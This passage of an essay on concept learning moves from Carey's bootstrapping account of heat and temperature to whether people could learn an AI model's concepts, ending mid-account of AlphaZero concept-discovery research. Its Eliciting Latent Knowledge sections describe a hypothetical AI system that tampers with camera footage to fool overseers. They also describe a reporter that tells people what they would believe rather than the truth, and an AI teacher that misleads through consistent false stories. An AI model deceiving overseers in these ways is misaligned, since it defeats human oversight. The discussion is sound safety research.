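In the case of heat, the student would need a hypothesis such as "temperature is how hot a body is, whatever its size, and heat is a different quantity that grows with size". She can frame this only if she already distinguishes the two, and no experiment can confirm for her a hypothesis she cannot frame. Temperature also seems to be the kind of concept Fodor thought must be innate, since, according to de Oliveira, physicists do not define it in terms of other concepts. The Florentine academicians would then have had the concept from birth without ever managing to use it. That is hard to believe,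 but it is hard to say which premise is wrong.

### Learning without a hypothesis

In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Carey accepted that most simple words lack definitions, but denied that all learning is hypothesis testing and denied that new concepts must be combinations of old ones. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, she distinguishes concepts that are primitive because they cannot be defined in other terms from concepts that are primitive because children have them from the start. Fodor's conclusion requires that concepts without definitions also be present from the start.

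Her simplest counterexample is the indigo bunting, a bird that steers by the stars when it migrates. The stars that mark north change over thousands of years, so evolution could not usefully have built in the present pattern. Instead, a nestling watches the night sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the centre of rotation. When experimenters in a planetarium made the sky turn around a different point, the birds later took that point as north. The birds learn which way is north without choosing among hypotheses or combining ideas they already had.

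Carey admits that a stored star pattern is probably a perception and not a concept. Her better example is a child who sees a kangaroo for the first time and forms a new concept, roughly "the same kind of animal as that". The child doesn't define the concept by a list of features, since she accepts that other kangaroos may look different and that she may be wrong about what makes something a kangaroo. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree that people can learn new primitive concepts and stress that they can do so in several ways.

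Children learn a new kind of animal easily because they already expect animals to come in kinds. Heat is harder to learn because nobody can point to a quantity of heat and say "the same kind of thing as that", and a student who thinks only of hotness does not expect there to be a second quantity.

### Learning the symbols first

For these harder cases, Carey proposes a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. According to *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011), learners first acquire a set of symbols, such as words, a formula or a diagram, and learn how they relate to each other. Carey calls these symbols placeholders because at this stage they have little meaning beyond those relations. Learners also know some facts about the world, which they describe using the concepts they already have. They then try to match the symbols to the facts, using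 analogies, thought experiments, limiting cases and inference from examples. The match is never perfect at first, and learners adjust both sides many times, often over years.

Her most detailed example is counting. A two-year-old can recite "one, two, three, four" while touching toys, but the words mean no more to her than "a, b, c, d". The child learns what "one" means, then 7 to 9 months later what "two" means, then "three" and "four". For larger groups she has only an approximate sense of size, too rough to tell 10 things from 11. Eventually she notices that when she counts three toys, she stops at the word she already uses for three. She also notices that each next word goes with one more toy, and infers that this holds for the rest of the words she can recite. "Seven" now means exactly seven, which she had no way to represent before. The whole process takes a year and a half to two years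 from when she learns to recite the list.

We can apply the same steps to heat and temperature. Suppose that Nadia, who is 13, has a single notion of hotness, and her teacher gives her a rule for water:

temperature = quantity of heat ÷ mass

Quantity of heat is measured in calories, counted from 0 °C, and mass in grams. Nadia understands division, so she can work out that 6,000 calories in 100 grams gives 60 °C. But "temperature" and "quantity of heat" are only placeholders for her so far, because she understands both as hotness, and the rule seems to mean that hotness is hotness divided by mass.

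She then heats two pans of water for the same time on identical burners. The thermometer rises 20 degrees in the pan with 100 grams and 10 degrees in the pan with 200 grams. She can describe this without distinguishing heat from temperature, because she only needs to mention burners, pans and thermometer readings.

Nadia's teacher suggests an analogy with sugar. The same spoonful sweetens a cup of tea more than a jug of it. Nadia already distinguishes the amount of sugar from the sweetness. Perhaps a burner adds something to the water the way a spoon adds sugar to tea, and the thermometer shows something more like sweetness.

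A thought experiment shows her that she needs this distinction. She imagines filling a cup from a bath at 40 °C. The water in the cup is as hot as the bath, and the bath is as hot as before. If hotness measures how much heat the bath has, the bath has lost none. She could then warm her hands with one cupful after another, and the nearly empty bath would still have all its heat.

A kettleful of boiling water, 1.5 kg, warms a 150 kg bath at 20 °C by about 0.8 degrees. A 0.05-gram drop of the same water warms it by less than 0.00003 degrees. As Nadia imagines smaller and smaller drops, the heat they could give shrinks towards nothing, but each drop is still at 100 °C, so heat and temperature can't be the same quantity.

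Finally, she uses the rule to predict a result. If 200 grams of water at 60 °C is mixed with 100 grams at 30 °C, the total heat is 12,000 + 3,000 = 15,000 calories, and dividing by 300 grams gives 50 °C. Adding the temperatures would give 90 °C, and taking their midpoint would give 45 °C. When the thermometer shows about 50 °C, she has a reason to trust the rule and use it in new cases.

In Carey's account, Nadia learned a rule by heart and then found out what its terms had to mean for it to work. She never had to state the distinction as a hypothesis using her old concepts. Her teacher gave her much of the help that nobody could give Black. As Carey points out, scientists have to propose their own placeholders as ideas worth exploring, while children get theirs from adults.

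Fodor could reply that the analogy with sugar gave Nadia the answer. She already had the concepts of amount and concentration, so "quantity of heat" could be "the amount of whatever the burner adds". Carey could answer that Nadia would at first have taken this phrase to mean hotness, because she thought burners added hotness. The dispute then depends on whether the phrase changed its meaning for her or she learned a new fact about burners.

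### Weight and density

Carey treats weight and density as the childhood counterpart of heat and temperature. In her study with Smith and Wiser, the young children who used "heavy" for both weight and density had a single concept. Carey calls it "degree of heaviness", by analogy with the Florentines' "degree of heat".

The notion fits with other beliefs that seem strange to an adult. Children are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs 0 grams, though they agree that a large piece weighs something. They think of weight as a property that some solid things have, so a thing can lose it by becoming small enough. They also barely distinguish air from nothing. To understand weight as a measure of how much matter there is, a child has to change her ideas of matter and weight together, which is why Carey thinks this involves more than correcting a belief.

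Carol Smith designed a curriculum to bring about this change, and Carey uses it as an example of bootstrapping. The lessons begin with what students can already describe, such as which objects float. When students are then asked how much a grain of rice weighs, most say 0 grams. But a scale can show the weight of 50 grains, which it could not do if each grain weighed nothing. The students also weigh a fingerprint and a signature on a very sensitive balance, which suggests that a reading of 0 may come from the scale and not from the object.

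At first, the formula for density, D = W/V, is a placeholder. A student who can divide will understand that one quantity equals another divided by a third, but she doesn't yet understand density and may have no clear idea of volume. She then works with pictures of dots in boxes, like those Wiser used for heat, in which dots stand for weight, boxes for volume, and dots per box for density. Students can't state a general rule about what floats until they have separated density from weight, because a heavy log floats and a light pebble sinks.

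Carey reports that each child answers consistently across many tasks, such as sorting things into matter and not matter, and ordering objects by weight or density. This is more consistency than diSessa's group found in children's ideas about force. Children's understanding of numbers also predicts their understanding of matter. Those who think all numbers are whole numbers tend to think that repeatedly halving a piece of matter will leave something that weighs nothing, while those who understand that numbers can be divided forever do not.

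According to Carey, a 1997 study by Smith and three colleagues found that a curriculum with these analogies and limiting cases worked better than a closely matched one without them. This is good evidence for the teaching methods but weaker evidence against Fodor, because a puzzle about rice could also help a student who was testing hypotheses in concepts she already had.

### Objections to bootstrapping

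In a commentary printed with the *Précis*, the psychologists Lance Rips and Susan Hespos argue that two parts of Carey's theory conflict. She says that learners build the new concepts out of old ones by some mental computation, and that nobody can translate the new concepts into the old. But a computation that leads from the old concepts to the new would seem to provide a translation. If there is no computation, bootstrapping explains nothing. Rips and Hespos would keep the computation and give up the claim that the two sets of concepts are incommensurable.

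Carey replies that bootstrapping builds a new language rather than translating between existing ones. Someone who translates "Je suis heureux" as "I am happy" says the same thing in a language they already have. Nadia's lessons led her from one concept to two, but that doesn't mean she could have said at the start "the bath has more heat and a lower temperature". The reply seems right, because a method for producing a new vocabulary need not include a way to say the same things in the old one.

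Rips and Hespos also doubt that Carey can distinguish a change of meaning from a change of belief. Learning that daisies cause hay fever does not change what "daisy" means, but learning about specific heat is supposed to change what "heat" means. They note that Carey admits she has no complete theory of meaning. She answers that only a few of the relations between concepts fix their meaning, such as the few that distinguish the later fluid theory of heat from the source-recipient picture and allow separate concepts of heat and temperature. This identifies the important relations after the fact, but she gives no general way to find them in a new case.

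Rey's main objection depends on the difference between possessing a concept and manifesting it. A person possesses a concept if she could come to use it, and manifests it if she can use it now. Rey allows that something like bootstrapping may explain how Nadia comes to manifest the concept of temperature. But he thinks she possessed it all along, so her expressive power has not grown.

Carey replies that, in this sense, everyone is born with every concept they will ever use, which nobody would deny and which explains nothing. For example, the bunting could have learned any of a vast number of star patterns as north, but it would be odd to say that it hatched with all of them. A teacher wants to know what Nadia can think now and how she could come to think more. Rey's distinction still preserves part of Fodor's position. If the new concept turned out to be a logical combination of old ones,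 learning it would not have increased Nadia's expressive power in the logician's sense, however hard the lessons had been.

Rey also says that an analogy needs two existing structures to compare. Carey agrees, but says that the learner builds them first. The child spends many months learning the list of counting words and the meanings of the first few, and only then compares the two.

Rey's remaining objection comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who noticed that any set of examples fits many rules. A child who has learned "one" to "four" could conclude that the list starts again after six, or that "five" names one particular group of toys. Rey says Carey has not explained why children choose the right rule. Carey answers that every theory of learning has this problem, and that a child compares only two small structures and so never considers most of the possible rules.

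Her evidence includes Alex, a grey parrot whom the psychologist Irene Pepperberg had trained for over 30 years. Alex could use the words "one" to "six" for groups of objects and for printed numerals. Pepperberg taught him the names of the numerals 7 and 8, which took about a year, and then taught him that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 bigger than 7. Nobody had ever shown him seven things and called them seven. The first time someone asked him how many objects were in a group of seven, he answered correctly. When asked to pick the group of seven or eight from three groups, he was right 11 times out of 12.

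Alex's training was equally consistent with 7 meaning any number above six. He drew the right conclusion without being told that he was right and, as far as anyone can tell, without considering thousands of alternatives. But he was one bird with very unusual training. He may also have already had an approximate sense of seven and eight. If so, he learned names for sizes he could roughly represent, which is less than Carey's children do.

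Others have objected that the process is circular, because a learner would need the new concept to know what to put in place of the empty symbol. In *Can Bootstrapping Explain Concept Learning?* (2017), the philosopher Jacob Beck develops this objection and offers a reply on Carey's behalf. He holds that a symbol can get its role from constraints on how a person computes with it, including constraints outside her mind. Nadia's rule shows how this might work. The arithmetic forces her to halve the temperature when she doubles the mass and keeps the heat the same, so she begins to use the term "heat" as the concept requires before she has the concept.

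### A program that learns to count

In 2012 the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman published a computer model of how children learn number words. They called the process bootstrapping, but the model learns exactly the way Fodor said all learners must. Carey describes the model in her reply to Rey.

The program receives groups of one to ten objects, each paired with its number word, and the words appear about as often as parents say them to children. It starts with 15 basic operations and ideas, including the order of the counting words and the abilities to recognize groups of one, two, three and four and to remove an object from a group. It combines these into possible meanings, favours short ones, and keeps those that fit the examples. After evaluating over 11,000 hypotheses, it arrives at a rule for counting any group up to ten.

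For a group of three, the rule first checks whether there is only one object. There are more, so it removes one and checks the remaining two. It removes another, leaving a single object, which it labels "one". It then moves along the list of number words once for each object it removed, to "two" and then "three". The program also goes through stages similar to children's, learning "one", "two" and "three" in order before it suddenly becomes able to count larger groups.

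The result shows that a learner can suddenly gain an ability without gaining any expressive power. Before the change, the program could not determine which word went with seven objects, yet it had contained every idea in the final rule from the beginning. So to establish a discontinuity, Carey has to show that children's earlier concepts could not be combined to express the new one. It is not enough to show that children find the new concept hard and then master it all at once.

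This work does not show that children learn this way. Carey objects that the researchers gave the program its logical tools without evidence that three-year-olds have them. They also chose only ideas that are useful for counting. A child knows much more than that and would have to search through far more hypotheses. In the program, knowing "one" does not help with learning "two", while in Carey's account the words get their meaning partly from each other.

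*A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition (2024)* describes a more flexible learner, which stores parts of its earlier discoveries and reuses them to build more complex concepts. It predicts that people who see the same evidence in a different order will learn different concepts. This plausibly explains why a lesson that fails in September can work in March. It doesn't obviously refute Fodor, because the new concepts are still combinations of old ones, though a learner with limited time might never have reached them without reusing earlier discoveries.

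The history of heat gives Fodor's side some support. Richmann's rule for mixing water multiplies mass by degrees, and for water alone that product is a good measure of quantity of heat. A learner who had the concepts of mass, multiplication and thermometer reading could in principle combine them as Richmann did, and use mixing experiments to extend the measure to mercury. So someone could define quantity of heat using only words the Florentines had, provided that "thermometer reading" meant the same to them as it does to us.

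Carey could answer that it didn't quite, because they took the reading as a measure of a source's strength. She could also say that having a formula is different from having the concept, as Nadia's first lesson showed. But the step from one concept to two seems to have been smaller for heat than the step from approximate to exact number is for a child.

### Translating and learning a language

Rips and Hespos's puzzle about translation resembles an objection Kuhn had already faced. In "Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability" (1983), he argued that philosophers had confused translating a language with learning it. An anthropologist who lives among people whose language nobody has translated can watch how they use a word, try it out, and learn from their corrections. She may become bilingual, using the word exactly as they do, and still find no equivalent in English. Children also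 learn their first language without translating it from another.

Kuhn illustrated the difference with the French word *doux*, which describes sweet honey, soft wool, bland soup and a gentle slope. An English translator needs a different word for each, but to a French speaker *doux* is one word with connected uses. English speakers can learn to use it, though no single English word covers all its uses.

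Scientific terms are harder, because people learn them in groups. To understand what earlier chemists meant by "phlogiston", a student also has to learn what they meant by "principle" and "element", because each of these terms helps to define the others. As Carey explains, the gloss that a historian puts before such a text adds to the reader's language so that she can read the text, rather than translating it for her.

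Fodor could accept all of this and still say that the anthropologist and the child do translate, into an inner language that everyone is born with. Kuhn's argument is about the languages people speak, so it does not settle whether that inner language exists. But it does show that a teacher doesn't need to find a sentence in Nadia's old vocabulary that means the same as the lesson.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thought historians could do more than Kuhn allowed. He pointed out that scientists usually have several ways of picking out what a term refers to. When the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley defined "phlogiston" as what burning things give off, the word referred to nothing. But when he described how to make "dephlogisticated air", he was talking about oxygen, or air with extra oxygen in it. A historian can tell from the context which way Priestley was using a term. Priestley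 and his contemporary Henry Cavendish could have done the same in conversation, so their theories did not stop them from understanding each other.

This works well for the Florentines' "degree of heat", since the context usually shows which of our two quantities they were measuring.

Kuhn replied that this is still not a translation, because choosing a different modern term for each sentence breaks up the reasoning that connects the sentences. We can therefore use Kitcher's method to judge whether a statement was true, but we also need to learn the old term to see why anyone would make that statement.

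Kitcher and Carey are closer than this may suggest. Christophe Heintz's *From core cognition to intuitive theories* (2012) traces Carey's notion of local incommensurability to Kitcher. Carey adds that a concept's meaning includes the inferences it supports, and these inferences can differ even when the references are clear.

Hilary Putnam made a more sweeping objection in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He argued that it is incoherent to call Galileo's ideas incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length, because describing them in English shows that English can express them.

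Kuhn answered that historians first learn the old language and then teach it to their readers. Carey says she does the same with children's ideas of weight. She shows her readers the children's answers without offering an English equivalent of "degree of heaviness", and they have to build a concept that would lead someone to give those answers. She thinks adult readers are also bootstrapping, from two concepts back to one.

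Putnam could still say that if a chapter of English can teach the notion to an English reader, English could express it all along. That depends on whether the chapter tells its readers what "degree of heaviness" means or only gives them enough practice to use it. We could ask the same about Nadia's teacher, who gave her a rule she did not understand and then some problems to use it on.

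## The proposal to teach people an AI model's concepts

Nadia's teacher already had both concepts and could check her work. Some AI researchers think people may have to learn concepts that no human teacher has, because only a trained AI model uses them. People could ask for those concepts to be explained in words they already know, or try to learn them much as Kuhn's anthropologist learns a language she cannot translate.

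Most work on explaining AI models translates their reasoning into concepts people already have. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) reviews these methods, which have worked especially well for skilled professionals, such as doctors, whose fields have an established vocabulary. The review leaves open whether people could learn new concepts by studying examples that a network separates internally.

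In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue more firmly for new words. Some would stand for human concepts that people want to teach to machines, and others for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good new word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something precise. Their demonstrations use new words to control the length and variety of an AI model's answers, so they are better evidence about steering a model than about what people can learn from one.

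### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the most detailed account of why translation might fail. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's main part is a predictor, an AI model that takes in a camera's view and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system runs many plans through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

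Some of these plans will be too complicated for people to follow. If a plan feeds the camera a false picture while a thief takes the diamond, the footage will look as reassuring as the footage from a plan that stops the thief. But the predictor could not get that footage right unless its calculations somehow accounted for the tampering. In this sense it "knows" about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI model to report truthfully what it knows, including what people cannot check.

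Christiano and colleagues would add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's calculations corresponds to the diamond and reports where it is. A human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when people judge wrongly, as when tampering fools them, and the answer matters most in those cases.

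To make the problem precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose, as an acknowledged simplification, that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. These concepts differ, but a short rule connects them. The direct translator would look through the points until it found the diamond, then give the matching human value.

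### Improving people's picture of the world

If people understood as much as the predictor does, they could label the difficult cases correctly, and a reporter that copied their old beliefs would fail its training. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to bring people closer to that understanding. They reject a strategy as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, even an unlikely one, because they want a method that works however the predictor reasons.

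The simplest strategy is to have one person operate the vault and try to fool the others. The operator knows what he did, so he can label footage that deceives everyone else. But he can only use tricks that a person could think of. Suppose people could find 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and he exploits the ninth. A reporter that simulated a person thorough enough to check all 100 would pass the training, but it would miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows.

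A more ambitious strategy uses AI assistants to help people do science and so improve their own understanding of the world. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest, but they object to the resources the strategy would require. The predictor got its concepts through gradient descent, an automatic process that repeatedly adjusts an AI model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, whereas people get theirs through arguments and experiments that they can follow. An AI model that can explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more resources to train than one that only predicts the folded shape.

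A solution to ELK is supposed to need only a little more computation than the system it replaces. If people need much more than that to learn the predictor's concepts, they will reach the limit before they catch up with the predictor. A reporter that simulated these better-informed people would then repeat their mistakes.

In the third strategy, imitative generalization, a computer searches through possible changes to the human network, so people don't have to discover anything themselves. It estimates how well people would predict events after each change and picks the one that helps them most. People then adopt the new network and use it to operate the vault and label the results.

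The counterexample to this strategy is an ontology mismatch, in which the AI model's concepts differ from human ones. The best network for predicting footage may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the footage very well but be unable to say whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues add in a footnote that the new network might instead keep the old variables but change their meanings, which would be worse if nobody noticed. Carey made a similar point about the Florentines, who used familiar words with different meanings from ours.

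They do not think this is hopeless, because people could study the finished network instead of having to discover it. They compare this to being handed the program that runs our universe, along with a way to watch ourselves in it. Discovering the program ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding which parts of it correspond to ordinary things might take only a few. The right match might be obvious once someone found it. But they want to explain how people would recognize the right match for any network, and they don't have an explanation.

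The rest of their proposals try to make training favour the direct translator without teaching people anything. For example, training could penalize complicated reporters, since a dictionary seems simpler than a simulated person. This works only if the predictor's concepts are fairly close to ours. With more layers between them, the dictionary gets longer, until simulating a person is simpler. So translation, like teaching, gets harder as the concepts diverge.

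These counterexamples are all imagined, and they do not show that any existing AI model has concepts so unlike ours. Christiano and colleagues think a mismatch like the one between everyday physics and atomic physics is a useful picture but not very likely. They worry more about messy mismatches that have no short description in any terms. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

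*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) suggests that an AI system's concepts are most likely to differ from people's in theories of how the world works. People have often replaced their own theoretical concepts with better ones, and a more capable AI system could go further. It may have no better way to sort everyday things, such as dogs and tables, than by the features people use. By this division, heat and temperature are theoretical concepts.

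### Leaving new concepts out

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and that have a clear answer for anyone who understands what happened. The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, later offered prizes for proposals and described the aim similarly, as honest answers to "straightforward" questions. It awarded $70,000 to 8 of the 25 entrants.

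Christiano and colleagues exclude explaining new concepts from narrow elicitation. They give the example of an AI model that represents flu as caused by viruses, while its overseers believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. The AI model does not have to teach them about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, it should answer that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people explain by miasma. But if a poisoner made the guests ill, it should answer that miasma was not the cause.

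This policy is sensible when the old word corresponds to roughly one thing in the world. It is less clear what to do when it corresponds to two, as with an undifferentiated concept of heat. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. They would not count the miasma case as a failure of ELK, because the overseers' idea is too limited to give the questions definite answers.

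Nobody seems to have applied the case of heat and temperature to teaching people an AI model's concepts. McCarthy's 1983 letter to Carey connected the Florentines with AI, but he was interested in programs that reason with confused concepts. In the proposal, the person has the confused concept and the AI system has the two later ones.

### An illustration with the cup and the bath

In this invented case, Omar has one concept for heat and temperature. He asks an AI system that has both concepts whether a cup of water at 90 °C or a bath at 40 °C "has more heat". With the masses used earlier, the bath could give off about 170 times as much heat as the cup. Omar wants to keep his daughter from scalding herself and to warm a tub holding 50 kg of water at 10 °C. He does not realize that these two goals raise different questions.

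The system could pick one sense and answer in that, but either answer could lead Omar to a mistake. If the answer is "the cup", Omar will keep his daughter away from the cup, but he may also pour it into the tub, which would warm the tub by only 0.4 °C, while pouring in the bath would warm it by 22.5 °C. If the answer is "the bath", Omar will warm the tub but may think that the cup is safer for his daughter.

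The system would avoid both mistakes by asking Omar what he wants the answer for, which is often the best policy. But this works only if Omar can name his purpose and the system can identify which quantity matters for it. No single translation of his word would work, because one that fits what he says about scalding will conflict with what he says about warming the tub.

The system could also answer in both senses, by saying that the cup is hotter and would burn a hand, while the bath would do more to warm the tub. This solves both of Omar's problems, and he can understand it without learning anything new, since he already knows what burning and warming are. But he may be puzzled that the hotter thing warms the tub less, and he will need to ask again about the next case. If he swaps the cup of water for the same weight of mercury at 90 °C, the answer won't help him work out that the mercury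 would warm the tub far less than the water would.

Alternatively, the system could teach Omar the difference between heat and temperature before it answers. He could then ask two clear questions and work out many other cases himself. But this is obviously the wrong policy if his daughter is reaching for the cup. Teaching first also has no natural stopping point. A strict teacher would go on to internal energy, which Omar does not need for the bath.

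Before choosing, the system would have to find out whether Omar lacks the distinction or has only worded his question loosely. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) separates these cases for systems that explain themselves using a list of concepts supplied by the user. A user who left a concept off the list can supply it if the system shows two situations and asks what is present in only one of them, but a user who never had the concept needs to be taught it, perhaps with a new label. The system could show Omar two pans of water at 60 °C, one with twice as much water. If he says that the fuller pan would warm the tub more although it is no hotter, he understands the distinction and only needs to reword his question.

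For a single question, it seems best to answer in both senses. Teaching becomes worthwhile when Omar has many related questions, or when he has to judge plans the system proposes for situations he hasn't met.

### What teaching could add

The main argument for teaching is that people can only ask about what they can think of. Christiano and colleagues accept that important things may happen that people don't understand and can't ask about, as long as the AI model answers plain questions about whether people are safe. They concede that narrow elicitation would miss subtle manipulation, such as an advertisement that changes someone's values years later through a mechanism nobody understands, and they hope to prevent such manipulation by other means. If people were taught the mechanism, they could look for it.

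They also give a reason for putting off the harder lessons. If AI systems keep people safe, people will have time to become wiser before they answer the hard questions. People may need new concepts to answer those questions, for instance to decide whether some strange form of life matters morally. This postpones the teaching but doesn't remove the need for it. The plan is reasonable if the questions about safety stay simple in the meantime.

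Teaching also helps people reason from one answer to the next. Omar can store the system's two answers as separate facts, but someone who has both concepts can see why they are compatible. When an overseer judges a plan with hundreds of steps, translating each step separately may lose the connections between them. Kuhn thought translation lost such connections in old scientific texts.

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) proposes a practical form of this. An AI system would use methods from computer tutoring programs to teach people concepts they lack, and people would supply the system with concepts it lacks. Both would count as "vocabulary reconciliation". Working in both directions makes sense, because a person who learns a new concept still needs to connect it to what she cares about. Wiser and Amin's lesson about the radiator made such a connection, and people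 who adopted the predictor's network would need a similar lesson about diamonds.

### Time, numbers and human limits

Baser's classes spent about 16 hours on heat and temperature, a single familiar distinction. At that rate, one person would need 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time study, to learn 1,000 unfamiliar concepts. Adults might learn faster, some concepts would be learned in groups, and different people could learn different ones. But an AI model may use far more than 1,000 concepts, and its successor may use others. Christiano and colleagues note that a useful change to the human network may be too large for one person to absorb in a reasonable time, apart from whether the person could understand it.

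The number of concepts would matter less if a few of them provided most of the understanding people need. Nobody has to learn every internal detail of an AI model to oversee it, just as Omar does not need to know about molecules. Choosing which concepts to teach is difficult because the people choosing do not yet have them. They might have to rely on the AI model to identify the important ones.

Some concepts may be beyond people altogether. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* compares the problem to that of a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a bag of electronics and has to explain how they work. The comparison illustrates how hard a short explanation would be, not a limit on human ability. People with nearly the same brains did eventually learn that physics, once they had mathematics, instruments and schools. The physicist would have had some success by teaching a class of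 children for twenty years.

Teaching would reach a true limit with a pattern that has no explanation short enough for anyone to hold in mind. The messy mismatches that worry Christiano and colleagues might be like this. For example, an AI model might predict well from a very large number of small correlations that do not combine into anything a person would call a concept. Translating them into a short answer would leave most of them out. No one yet knows how much of what AI models represent is of this kind.

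### What would play the thermometer's part

An AI system that teaches people could also mislead them, so *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* calls explanation by the AI system an extra point of failure. Learning a concept from a dishonest teacher may be worse than getting a dishonest answer, because the learner will also use the concept to judge later answers.

Nadia could check the rule with a thermometer, so she did not have to trust her teacher. She could read the thermometer before she understood the rule, and her teacher did not control the reading. A check on an AI model's concept would need both features.

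In some subjects, people can test a new concept with observations they already know how to make. If an AI model teaches a biologist a new way of grouping proteins, she can use it to predict the result of a familiar laboratory test. In the vault example, people can also read the camera footage without any new concepts, but the AI system may have tampered with the camera, so even perfect predictions of the footage would be no evidence that the diamond was there. Imitative generalization has this weakness because it chooses what people should believe by how well those beliefs predict what they will observe.

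The learner could instead test whether her new concept predicts what the AI model does. If she sorts new examples as the model does, she has probably learned something close to its concept. But a dishonest teacher could give her a simpler concept that agrees with the model's in every case she is likely to try. The human simulator passes its training in the same way.

She could also ask many connected questions and look for answers that conflict. Christiano and colleagues considered such checks for reporters and suspect that a bad reporter could always find some consistent false story, though they think keeping it consistent might take so much computation that honesty would be easier. A human learner could try far fewer questions than an automatic check.

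Another possibility is to look inside the AI model. *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?* points out that a thermometer automates sticking a finger in something to see how hot it is. It suggests that interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine the insides of neural networks, could similarly automate a person's inspection of part of a network. Such a tool would have the advantage of not depending on what the AI system says about itself.

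People would then have to know that the tool was right. *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* describes the same problem with early thermometers. To know that a thermometer is accurate, one seemingly must already know the real temperature, which requires an accurate thermometer. Experimenters dealt with this problem by comparing methods that could go wrong in different ways, as Black did when he checked his thermometer with mixtures of water.

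Researchers could do the same with an AI model's concept by comparing a tool's reading with the learner's predictions and with events they can observe independently. The comparison would be less convincing if every tool relied on the same assumption about how the network stores information. Christiano and colleagues also warn that if a human concept corresponds to something very complicated inside the AI model, a search for that concept could essentially create the structure researchers were hoping to find.

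Even a good thermometer measured only temperature, so Black had to find other ways to measure heat. If an AI model divides one of our concepts into two, a tool that measures only one of them could leave a learner in the same position as the Florentine academicians, who had accurate readings and no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

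## Experiments in teaching people an AI model's concepts

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that an AI model has and people lack. Programs have played better than any person for decades, and centuries of study have left a good record of what people know about the game. People can also check a new idea without trusting the program that produced it, because a better plan wins more games.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses the network to compare lines of play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in the trained network, although it had not been trained on human games.

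Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people do not have and tried to teach them to four chess grandmasters. They had released a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.

### Finding a concept in the network

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that has to help someone solve a task and should contain nothing irrelevant. Someone who has learned the concept of a beak, for example, can pick out the beaks on birds she has never seen.

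They assume that AlphaZero's network represents a concept as a direction. When the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in the two layers they searched. The direction for a concept is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept. Other researchers have found many concepts in neural networks this way, but the method would miss any that a network stores in a more complicated form.

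Schut and colleagues did not want to start from concepts that people had already named, so they started from AlphaZero's choices. In a given position its search prefers one line of play and rejects others. If the preferred line serves some purpose, a direction that represents the purpose should score higher along that line than along a rejected one. Writing v for the concept, and z⁺ and z⁻ for the network's numbers after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, the condition is

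v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Suppose a layer had only three numbers. The preferred line gives (4, 1, 2) and then (5, 2, 2), and the rejected line gives (1, 1, 3) and then (2, 3, 2). The direction (1, 0, 0) meets the condition because the preferred line scores higher on it both times, 4 to 1 and then 5 to 2. The direction (0, 1, 0) fails because the preferred line scores lower after the second move, 2 to 3. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

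Many directions usually meet the conditions, so a computer picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most entries at zero. In practice the scores must differ by some margin, because otherwise a list of all zeros would meet every condition. To reduce noise, Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves.

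They searched for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the other. These positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

### Teachable to a machine, missing from human games

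Most of the directions found this way were useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether they could teach a concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero. This version chose the same move as the finished version in less than 20 per cent of the positions that exemplified the concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the finished version on some of these positions and tested it on others.

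After 50 passes through a small set of examples of a concept, a student played such positions as well as AlphaZero would have after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. However, the students who had studied a concept also did better than the others on random positions, so part of the benefit may have come from the examples being unusually instructive in general, not from the concept they shared.

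This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. It tests whether a concept is useful and can be taught. But the student was an earlier version of the teacher and already represented the board in much the same way, so a concept it learned easily might still be very hard for a person.

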